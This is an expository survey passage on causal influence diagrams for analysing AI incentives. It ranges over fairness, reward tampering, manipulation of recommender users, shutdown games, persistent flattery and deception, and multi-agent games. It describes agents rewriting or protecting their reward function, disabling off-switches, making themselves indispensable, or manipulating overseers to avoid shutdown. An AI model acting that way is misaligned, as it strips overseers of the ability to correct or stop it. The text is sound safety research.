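A policy responds to a variable X if setting X from outside would change the decision in at least one case. Formally, there must be some value x and some setting ε of the random inputs for which

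Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where Dₓ is the decision after the intervention do(X = x). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

The first step in analysing the grade predictor is to remove the links from nonrequisite observations. Gender is one, because it carries no information about grades. The link from high school stays because the school does carry such information, and this leaves a path from race to high school to predicted grade. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, although race isn't one of the model's inputs. An applicant from a weak school might have attended a better one, and received a higher prediction, if their race had been different.

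This is a problem under a standard called counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and others proposed in 2017. A policy meets the standard for a sensitive attribute if changing that attribute would not change the probability of any decision about a given person. If a is the person's actual attribute and a′ an alternative,

P(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy violates this standard if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. An earlier test by Kusner and colleagues checks only whether the attribute is upstream of the decision. It flags gender as well as race, because a predictor with access to gender could use it. The response incentive criterion shows that a predictor can be optimal without using gender.

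Removing the high-school input removes the path from race to the prediction, and with it the possible response incentive. But gender is then the only input left, and it doesn't help predict grades. The model can do no better than predict the same grade for every applicant, so in this small example, making the model fair means its predictions no longer help the university distinguish between applicants.

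The redesigned predictor also has a weakness that a check for response incentives would miss. Race now has value of information, because it is evidence about the high school, which is no longer an input. If someone later added an input that correlated with race, the model might gain by using it. In the original design, race had no value of information because it added nothing useful once the model had the high school. A designer therefore needs to check for value of information as well as response incentives.

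The older concept can also distinguish cases that response incentives can't. Berkeley once admitted a higher proportion of male applicants than female applicants, largely because women had applied to more competitive departments. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues imagined two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to admit the right number of students to each department, while the other covertly uses department choice to skew its gender balance. Both graphs admit a response incentive on gender, since gender affects department choice and department choice affects admission. Only the second university could gain by knowing an applicant's gender.

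An outsider applying this test would have to know what each university was trying to achieve, and the second university would have good reason to hide it. Machine learning developers are in a better position because they choose the objective they train a model on.

A response incentive can be desirable for safety. An AI system with a shutdown button should have a response incentive on the button, since pressing it should change what the system does. But the definition requires only that the decision change in some way, so a system that responded by copying itself to another computer would also satisfy it.

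### What the criteria can prove

The 2021 paper proves that all four criteria are sound and complete for graphs with one decision. A criterion is **sound** if it never rules out an incentive that some model on the graph has. It is **complete** if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. So if a complete criterion doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one set of functions and probabilities on the graph produces it, and the graph is said to admit the incentive.

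To prove that the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives is sound, suppose there is no path from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either the decision can't affect X, or X can't affect the utility. In both cases, replacing X with X(d) leaves the utility unchanged, so there is no incentive.

To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let every variable on it copy the one before it, with values of 0 or 1, and set every other variable to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value that a decision of 0 would have given it, the utility would be 0. This model therefore has the incentive, and the same construction works for any graph with such a path.

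The criterion for value of information is harder to prove complete. Researchers had known since 1998 that it was sound, but Everitt and colleagues believed theirs was the first correct proof of completeness. The proof must show that an observation can improve the agent's choice, not only that it is correlated with utility. For example, a weather forecast may help a traveller predict how enjoyable the beach will be, but it doesn't help them choose between the beach and the city if the beach is better in any weather. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 overlooked this distinction.

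Value of information depends only on probabilities, so its criterion works even if some arrows in the diagram aren't causal. The other three concepts need a fully causal graph. For example, if the post fully determined the user's opinion, a modeller could delete the arrow from opinion to clicks and let clicks depend on the post alone. The new diagram would predict the same clicks under every policy, but it would have no path through opinion, so the analysis would no longer show an incentive to control opinion.

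Even with the right graph, the criteria can only rule incentives out, just as d-separation can only rule out dependence. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The recommender gains 0.35 clicks per post through opinion, but its graph would be the same if it gained 0.0001.

A graph can admit an incentive that the real system lacks. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested that this might be rare. They cited Christopher Meek's theorem that variables that aren't d-separated are dependent under almost all assignments of probabilities to the graph, and thought it could probably be adapted to incentives. Carey still listed how often the mismatch occurs as an open question in 2024.

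The recommender example suggests that the answer differs between concepts. When the polarising post is the best choice, the instrumental control incentive on opinion disappears only if, by coincidence, both posts are equally likely to polarise users, or polarised and moderate users click on the polarising post at the same rate.

Value of information can be zero much more easily. If moderate users clicked on polarising posts at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.4, polarising posts would be best for all three groups. Knowing a user's group would then be worth nothing, even if the numbers changed slightly. So Meek's result can't extend to value of information in general, and a designer should expect some false alarms.

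### Graphs with several decisions

All these definitions assume a single decision. To apply them to a model with several decisions, the modeller can fix the policies for all but one, which turns the other decisions into ordinary chance variables. But the result may then depend on which policies the modeller chooses.

Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials that opens only when both are at 9. If the first decision sets the first dial to 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If the first decision sets it to 8, the agent has no such incentive, because the lock can't open wherever the second dial is set.

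Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, from strongest to weakest. The incentive at one decision may hold

1. under every policy for the other decisions
2. under every optimal policy
3. under at least one optimal policy
4. under at least one policy of any kind.

The lock has the second version but not the first. The versions that consider only optimal policies suit a fully trained system, while the other two also apply to a system that hasn't learned to act optimally.

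The single-decision criteria are still useful here. A designer can treat all the other decisions as chance variables and apply the criterion for a given incentive. If the criterion rules the incentive out, none of the four versions can occur. If it doesn't, the weakest version is the only one the graph is certain to admit.

Value of information is harder to determine when an agent makes several decisions, because it may forget things between them. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. A weaker condition, called **solubility** or sufficient recall, lets the agent forget information that is no longer useful. In a soluble graph, the agent can find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last decision, which makes it easier to tell which observations matter. Chris van Merwijk and others published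 a complete criterion for value of information in soluble graphs in 2022.

In an insoluble graph, an agent may lack information from one decision that would help it make another. For example, suppose one system chooses two posts for the same page, but makes each choice without access to the other. If clicks depend on how well the posts go together, neither choice can be worked out first, because the best post for each position depends on the post in the other.

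Existing criteria can show that some observations in insoluble graphs are useless. It was unclear whether the others could matter or whether the criteria were too weak to rule them out. Carey proved that such observations can matter in a large class of insoluble graphs, but in 2024 there was still no complete criterion for all such graphs.

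## Changing a design to remove a risky incentive (from 2019)

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested that their diagrams could help researchers design algorithms with better incentives. The obvious way is to break that path. A designer can stop the agent from affecting the variable, for instance by encrypting it, or stop the variable from affecting the agent's utility. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues didn't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Most proposals therefore change the utility.

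### Tampering with the reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from a program running on a nearby computer. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, Θₜ, which is what that program computes at step t. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so it can earn more by changing the state of the world or by changing the program. Changing the program corresponds to the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. If people train the reward function with feedback, the agent's influence on their feedback creates the same path.

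The paper's main example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

**Current-reward optimisation**, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, makes the agent score its plans with the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

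Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Rewriting the program then gains the agent nothing directly, because its plan is still scored with the old function. But the change also has an indirect effect through the agent's later actions (A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃), which will serve the new function and score badly under the old one. An agent that anticipates this will protect its current function. In the grid, it avoids being corrected by walking around the user, and it collects rocks.

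A second version ignores this effect and plans as if it will always pursue its current function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The direct route crosses the user's square, the user corrects the function, and the agent collects diamonds. However, the agent has no reason to seek a correction either. If the user stood somewhere else, it would keep collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues see a use for both versions. An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function will protect it from accidents, while one that ignores them will let the user change it. Both versions need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might rewrite it to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not the future reward function. The version that anticipates changes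 also needs the reward function to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

An algorithm can behave like either version without anyone intending it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), by Langlois and Everitt, studies agents whose actions someone can override, for example with an off-switch. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best available action will always come next, so it learns to ignore interruptions. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, learns from the action that does come next. If that is taken to be the action the agent chose, Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning. If it is taken to be the action carried out after any override, Sarsa tries to disable the off-switch, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

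Another remedy lets the agent plan for corrections but prevents it from influencing which reward function it expects to learn. In one version, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the user's real preferences determine the utility, and feedback is only evidence about them. The agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This can still do harm, since the agent might get more information by forcefully interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to preferences, because the agent never observes the preferences and can't learn the relationship from data. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

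The other version uses the reward function the user would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent can't change what would have happened, but if it does something alarming and the user responds by changing the reward function, it may disregard the change because the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this approach with the agent that ignores future changes, so that the user can replace the whole learning process if it goes wrong.

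An agent can still manipulate the information its reward function receives, even when the function itself is protected. A self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and then stop driving. In the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function should score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that needs to predict what it will see next has reason to keep track of which diamonds are real, so the pictures need not increase its reward.

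This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. For example, a predictive model might encode 90% confidence in one of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may resist having its predictive model updated, so here too the designer may prefer an agent that ignores future changes.

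Even combined, these methods only remove the gain from tampering. A badly chosen reward function that runs correctly on accurate information can still reward the wrong thing. The paper also derives its claims from diagrams and leaves building and testing practical algorithms to later work.

### Manipulating users

The recommender's risky path runs from posts through the user's opinion to clicks. Writing a better reward function would require its designers to decide which opinions users ought to have. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues suggested instead scoring the recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user, but changing the user's opinion no longer affects its score.

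Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general method. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Examples include people's political beliefs and the program that computes an agent's reward. A share price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid deliberately moving it.

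A **path-specific objective** scores each action a by the utility it would produce if the delicate variable Z behaved as it would have under a default action ā:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The agent is still scored on every effect of its action that doesn't pass through Z. If the neutral post is the recommender's default, 10% of users count as polarised whichever post is being scored. The polarising post then scores 0.45 and the neutral post 0.57, so the recommender now chooses the neutral post. This lowers the platform's actual click rate from 0.80 to 0.57.

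The result depends on the default. If the polarising post were the default, 80% of users would count as polarised, and the polarising post would score higher, by 0.80 to 0.36. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to simulate how Z would develop under a policy that the designers trust. Designers who can't do that can use a rule of thumb for how Z usually changes, or freeze Z at its present value. Current-reward optimisation treats the reward function as the delicate variable and freezes it in this way.

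They demonstrate the frozen version with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path takes the long way, because pushing the person doesn't raise a plan's score.

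If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the second agent takes the short way and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the agent adapts to changes that it didn't deliberately cause. They tested this with an agent that acts randomly a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by accident and then benefits, which raises its average score to 1.43. The agent has no incentive to push the person or to rescue them.

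#### When influence is accidental

Removing an incentive stops an agent from choosing an action because of its effect on the delicate variable, but the agent may still choose that action for another reason. Suppose moderate users click the polarising post at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.4. With opinions held at the neutral distribution, that post now scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, which beats 0.57. The recommender shows it to everyone and polarises 80% of them, although it has no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

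For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that a delicate variable must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting their files prevents accidents, but it won't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are similarly hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose. One example of accidental harm is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder.

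Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation by David Krueger and others, in which neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. All three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time.

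But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. The simulation therefore supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces influence, but also shows that this change isn't enough when the variable is unstable.

The path-specific effect is also hard to measure in practice, because nobody can observe how often users would have clicked if their opinions had developed differently. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the effect, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Carey points to work by Micah Carroll and others, who infer preferences from gradual shifts in users' behavior over long sequences of interaction.

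#### Penalising change instead

An **impact measure** subtracts a penalty for moving a variable W away from its baseline value W′:

score = U − λ × distance(W, W′)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In the original recommender, the polarising post changes the opinions of 70% of users compared with the neutral post. If distance is the share of users whose opinions change, the polarising post scores 0.80 − 0.7λ and the neutral post scores 0.57, so the recommender switches to the neutral post once λ exceeds about 0.33. If moderate users click on polarising posts at a rate of 0.7, the polarising post gets 0.86 clicks, and λ must exceed about 0.41 for the penalty to work. An impact measure can therefore prevent accidental influence that a path-specific objective allows, but only if the designers set the penalty high enough.

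The penalty instead adds an arrow to the diagram, from opinion to utility. This gives the recommender an incentive to control opinion and keep it near the baseline. If users discovered new interests on their own, the recommender could gain by steering them back.

Carey argues that the choice between a path-specific objective and an impact measure depends on what the designers are worried about. If they are worried about manipulation, a path-specific objective lets preferences change for other reasons. If political activists are using the platform to radicalise people, the designers may want the recommender to actively resist this, which an impact measure rewards. They then need to know what opinions should look like, a judgement that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

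### Resisting shutdown

An agent that can earn more by continuing to run may gain by preventing people from switching it off. Carey's thesis includes a chapter, first published with Everitt in 2023, that asks what would make shutdown safe. A **shutdown game** is a causal influence diagram with the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The system first makes a decision D₁, which may influence whether the human asks it to shut down (H = 0). It then makes a decision D₂, which may determine whether it shuts down (S = 0). U is the human's utility, not the system's score, and U = 0 means a neutral outcome. Other variables can lie between these variables, and the human can also shut the system down directly.

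Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is at least zero if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down when asked. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever the information available to them implies that continuing would be worse than shutting down. The system must act so that this holds with probability 1.
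- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the human below zero on average, so E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

The proof considers two kinds of situation. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, letting the system run is at least as good as shutting it down. The human's average utility is therefore at least as high as it would be if the system were always shut down, and caution ensures that the average utility of shutdown is not below zero. The guarantee covers only the average, so a particular person can still come to harm.

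The example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking. The person is equally likely to value the conversation or be harmed by it. Continuing the conversation gives them a utility of 1 if they value it and −1 if it harms them, while shutting down the chatbot gives 0. If the chatbot manipulates the person, they ask for the opposite of what is good for them.

| Does the chatbot manipulate? | What it does when told to stop or continue | Human's expected utility |
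|---|---|---|
| No | Obeys | 0.5 |
| No | The opposite | −0.5 |
| Yes | Obeys | −0.5 |
| Yes | The opposite | 0.5 |

Obedience fails in the second and last rows, and vigilance fails in the third. Vigilance holds in the last row despite the manipulation, because the chatbot stops whenever the conversation would do harm. Letting it proceed is therefore never worse than shutdown. The two inversions cancel out, and the person benefits as long as the chatbot is right about what they value. If they only wanted it to do as it was told, their utility would be −1, which is worse than under shutdown.

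Carey and Everitt use such changes of mind to test whether a human is in control. They prove that if a system is obedient and ensures vigilance, it is never worse than shutdown on average, even if the person's values and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't undermine vigilance. Only a system with both properties passes this test for every such change.

Shutting down the chatbot does no harm, so the table can't show why caution matters. Suppose instead that a system takes over a power network and does harm worth −1, but switching it off would cause a blackout worth −2. A vigilant human would let it run, so the system would never have to disobey. It would satisfy the first two conditions by making itself indispensable, and still leave the human worse off.

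Each condition is also hard to meet in practice. Obedience requires every copy or helper the system has created to stop as well, and it isn't always clear how to safely shut down something like a power network. Vigilance depends on the overseer as much as the system, and may require constant supervision. Vigilance also doesn't rule out all manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer might let it continue because the overall result is good.

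They then examined algorithms that might produce such a system. **Utility indifference** gives the system a compensating reward if people ask it to shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the request. But when making its first decision, the system plans as if no request will come, so it may build helpers that won't shut down.

**Causal indifference** makes the system plan both for receiving a shutdown request and for not receiving one, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. This is a path-specific objective with the request as the protected variable. If the penalty for disobeying is large enough, the system has reason to stay able to shut down and to avoid creating disobedient helpers. It still has no incentive to tell the human what they need to know. The proof that this method works must also assume that a system indifferent to the request will leave the human vigilant,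 which is similar to the stability assumption for the recommender.

Under CIRL, the system serves the human's preferences directly, but it may ignore instructions if it starts with mistaken beliefs about those preferences. Carey and Everitt also propose maximising an ordinary objective with the three conditions as constraints. This works by definition if some policy meets the constraints, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could build a system to maximise it instead. Approximate methods might help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising effects that are hard to reverse, but nobody has shown that these meet the conditions.

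### Restricting beliefs and removing goals

Most of these redesigns assume that the agent optimises the utility in the diagram using a correct model of the world. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with a false model can keep flattering, hallucinating or deceiving because these are the best choices according to that model, and the agent's own experience never corrects it.

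In this framework, an agent can hold only a certain range of models, each of which predicts the consequences of every action. The range is misspecified if it doesn't include an accurate model. The agent settles on whichever models best fit the results of its own actions, and takes the action that is best according to those models. An action is **Berk-Nash rationalizable** if it belongs to a set in which every action is the best choice under some belief the agent could learn by taking only actions in that set.

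For example, suppose users approve of 60% of an assistant's flattering answers and 70% of its honest ones, and that the assistant can hold only two models:

| | Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% |
| Truth | 60% | 70% |

If the assistant always flatters, it sees 60% approval. Model A fits this better than model B, and flattery is the best choice under model A, so the assistant keeps flattering. If the assistant is always honest, model B fits perfectly and honesty is the best choice under it, so either behaviour can last. Occasional honest answers wouldn't make a flattering assistant switch, because model A fits the evidence better until about half the answers are honest. Raising the real approval of honesty wouldn't help if the assistant never tried it. But if the designers removed model A or added the true model, flattery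 would no longer be the best choice under any model the assistant could learn.

Xu and colleagues use a theorem by the economists Esponda and Pouzo to find every behaviour that could last. They start with all possible actions, remove any that no learnable belief would justify, and repeat with those that remain. With probability 1, every action that the agent settles on, or keeps returning to, is among the actions left at the end. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules don't change, that the agent's beliefs come to concentrate on the best-fitting models, and that its actions become optimal given those beliefs.

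If only safe actions survive, the agent's long-run behaviour will be safe. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does while it is still learning, and an unsafe action can survive without the agent ever settling on it. Rationalizability by itself shows only that a behaviour is possible in the long run, although Xu and colleagues call the observed failures "structural necessities".

They apply the framework to language models and derive conditions under which flattery becomes permanent or alternates with other behaviour, and conditions under which deception persists whatever the real penalty. They report that experiments on six families of models matched these predictions. They conclude that developers should design the range of beliefs an agent can hold instead of only adjusting its rewards. Doing this for a large language model would be much harder than deleting a row from a table, because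 developers would have to find out which models of the world it can represent and make the dangerous ones impossible.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026) try instead to build a system without goals of its own. Their proposed Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a prior and updating correctly on all the data. Most text enters the data as a record that somebody made a claim, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say and want instead of imitating them.

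The central requirement, **consequence-invariance**, is that what happens after anyone uses a prediction must never affect training. In causal terms, no path runs from a prediction through the world to the training signal. A share-price predictor would violate this requirement if it learned from prices that its own forecasts had moved. It would meet the requirement if it learned only from a fixed set of old prices and its developers didn't use the results of its forecasts to choose the next version.

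The Predictor also acts as its own guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase is above a threshold, the system gives no answer. This would fail if the Predictor underestimated harm in just the cases that mattered, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

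They prove that the probability is small under certain assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous Predictors are. To cause the kinds of harm they consider, a Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors across different questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, even among those with the same training loss, and that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour the ones that do.

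The argument for rarity is the part most open to doubt. If a disaster required 40 errors, each with an independent probability of one in ten, the chance of them all occurring would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single flaw caused all 40, the chance could be close to one in ten. The theorem therefore depends on training being unlikely to produce, by accident, a single flaw that causes a dangerous pattern of errors.

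Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover dangers that the data give no reason to expect, because it measures harm by the probabilities that the data support. Nor does it cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They specify what the program that labels the data must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it. People can still build an agent around the Predictor, and the guarantee doesn't cover the goals they give that agent.

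## Models with several decision-makers, and definitions of intention and deception (2003 to 2024)

An agent's best policy often depends on what other agents do. The incentive criteria of 2021 could handle this only by holding the other agents' policies fixed, although those agents might change their policies in response. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had already extended influence diagrams to games in 2003, to represent and solve games more efficiently. Their **multi-agent influence diagram** assigns each decision node and utility node to an agent. AI researchers later required the arrows to be causal and used the diagrams to define when a system intends an outcome or deceives someone.

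### Why a diagram is smaller than a game tree

Hammond and colleagues use a job market as their main example. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they work hard, and decides whether to offer them a job.

- The worker gains 5 from a job. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2.
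- The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Rejecting a lazy worker costs it nothing.

A game is usually drawn as a tree that branches at every event and every choice. This game's tree has seven branching points and eight endings, and dotted lines join the points that the hiring system can't tell apart. The diagram has only five nodes: the worker's temperament, two decisions and two utilities. It has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision, which shows that the system can't see temperament.

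The difference grows quickly in larger games. Suppose ten players each choose between two options at the same time, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of two neighbours. The tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings with ten payoffs each, or 10,240 numbers. The diagram needs a table of 2³ = 8 entries for each player's payoff, or 80 numbers in total. If every payoff depended on all ten choices, the diagram would also need 10,240 numbers.

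### Which decisions depend on each other

Solving a game is easier if the analyst knows which decisions must be solved together. A decision rule is the part of a policy that covers one decision. The rule at decision D′ is **strategically relevant** to decision D if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal.

Koller and Milch found a graphical test for whether the rule at one decision, D′, can be relevant to another decision, D. The analyst adds a node Π′, representing the rule at D′, with an arrow into D′. The rule can be relevant if and only if Π′ is not d-separated from the utilities that belong to D's owner and lie downstream of D, given D and what its owner observes when making that decision.

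In the job market, let D be the hiring decision and D′ the worker's choice about university. The path Π′ → education ← temperament → firm's utility has a collider at education. The hiring system observes education, which opens the path, so the worker's rule is relevant to the hiring decision. The firm can't tell how strongly a degree indicates temperament until it knows which workers get degrees. The hiring rule is also relevant to the worker's choice because it determines whether a degree leads to a job, so neither decision can be solved first.

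If the hiring system could also see temperament, that observation would block the path. The firm's best rule would then be to hire hard workers and reject lazy ones, whatever their education. Workers would bear the cost of university for no benefit, so none would go.

Like the incentive criteria, this test is sound and complete, as *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains.

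A relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow wherever one rule is relevant to another. Equilibria are easier to compute when this graph has no loops, according to *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). If the graph has a loop, as in the job market, one option is to search for the rules in the loop together. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance graphs to compare ways of coordinating learning agents, such as having a coordinator guide every agent or intervening on a single agent before any of them choose their strategies.

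### Interventions that players know about

Predicting a game's outcome requires an assumption about how the players choose. The standard one is that they reach a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of policies from which no player could gain by changing only their own. With these payoffs, the job market has three sorts of equilibrium:

- **Nobody studies.** The firm hires workers without degrees. It may have any rule for graduates, because it never meets one. The worker's expected utility is 5.
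- **Some hard workers study.** A hard worker goes to university with probability 0.5, and a lazy one never goes. The firm hires every graduate, and hires non-graduates with probability 0.8. The worker's expected utility is 4.
- **Everybody studies.** The firm hires every graduate, and would hire a non-graduate with probability 0.6 at most. The worker's expected utility is 3.5.

Hammond and colleagues call a model a **causal game** if every arrow is causal whatever policies the players choose. This requirement lets them work out what an intervention would do. They also give every node a **mechanism variable**, which holds the decision rule for a decision node and the probabilities or payoffs that determine a chance or utility node.

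Arrows between mechanism variables show what each player takes into account when choosing a rule. In the job market, one arrow runs from the worker's rule to the firm's rule and another runs back, so the mechanism variables can form loops even though the ordinary variables can't. Other researchers used mechanism variables to test whether a system is an agent.

A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and the players know about it when they choose their policies. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable. For example, a government's decision to send every worker to university is pre-policy if the players know about it when they choose their policies, and post-policy if they don't.

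The firm keeps its old hiring rule if it doesn't know about the programme. If it knows, it can work out that a degree is no longer evidence of hard work. Hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the firm hires everyone. The worker gains 5 from the job and loses 1.5 on average by going to university.

| Equilibrium before the programme | Worker's utility without it | With it, if the firm doesn't know | With it, if the firm knows |
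|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies, and the firm would reject graduates | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Some hard workers study | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everybody studies | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the hidden programme leaves every worker with the cost of university and no job. Telling the firm about the programme in advance is worth 5 points to the worker.

Hammond and colleagues calculate the result of the hidden version of this programme, and also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know and would reject graduates, as in the first row, the worker's expected utility is 1.75.

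If we instead observe that a worker went to university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody studies, and the expected utility is either 4 or 3.5. The value of 4 comes from the equilibrium in which only hard workers choose university. It is higher than any value for the compulsory programme because hard workers find university less of a burden.

Counterfactual questions need one more assumption, because players may choose at random. Many deterministic rules, each combined with a hidden random input, would make the firm hire 80% of non-graduates. These rules can imply different things about what the firm would have done with a particular worker in other circumstances. Hammond and colleagues assume that a player randomises independently for each rule it might adopt and each situation it might observe. Vonk and colleagues leave counterfactuals out of their practical guide to causal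 games because other researchers have questioned how useful counterfactuals are in practice.

### When a game has several equilibria

The job market's payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question about a game by giving one value for each equilibrium, or a bound such as the lowest value. A prediction that a design is safe has to hold in every equilibrium the players might reach. For instance, it would be wrong to promise that workers will get at least 3.5 under the hidden university programme, because this is true in only two of the three rows.

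Even that may not be enough. In an example from Vonk and colleagues, a defender has threatened to retaliate if attacked. The defender decides whether to mean the threat or bluff at the same time as an adversary decides whether to attack.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Defender means it | −1,000 for both | 1 for the defender, −1 for the adversary |
| Defender bluffs | −1 for the defender, 1 for the adversary | 0 for both |

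If neither side randomises, there are two equilibria. Either the defender would carry out its threat and the adversary does not attack, or the defender is bluffing and the adversary attacks. If the defender follows its policy from the first equilibrium and the adversary follows its policy from the second, both lose 1,000, an outcome that occurs in neither equilibrium. Two AI systems trained separately could reach this outcome, each with a policy that was optimal against the opponent it had learned to expect.

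Game theorists can discard some equilibria by requiring every policy to stay optimal in each subgame, a self-contained part of the game. Suppose the adversary can see whether the defender is bluffing. In one equilibrium, the defender bluffs because the adversary would attack either way. But the adversary would lose 1,000 points by attacking a defender who wasn't bluffing, so its plan to attack either way isn't credible. In the only equilibrium that meets the requirement, the defender doesn't bluff and the adversary doesn't attack, although it would have attacked if the defender had bluffed.

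Hammond and colleagues show that a diagram often has more subgames than the tree for the same game, so applying the test to the diagram can rule out more of these empty threats. The job market's tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game, so applying the test to the tree removes none of its equilibria. A larger version of the deterrence game, in which the defender may be strong or weak and sends an explicit or vague message, has eight.

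### What groups could have prevented

Calculating an equilibrium requires knowing every player's utilities. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) introduces a model that doesn't need them, the **causal concurrent game structure**. It is built from a structural causal model in which some variables belong to agents. The agents act in the order in which their variables affect one another, and each combination of actions leads to a new state. The model can be used to work out what any group of agents could bring about or prevent at each step, whether or not they would have a reason to.

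In one example, a car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted. A detection system signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, which brakes and avoids a collision. If either the detection system or the assistant had acted differently, the car would have crashed, so each action is a cause of the safe outcome.

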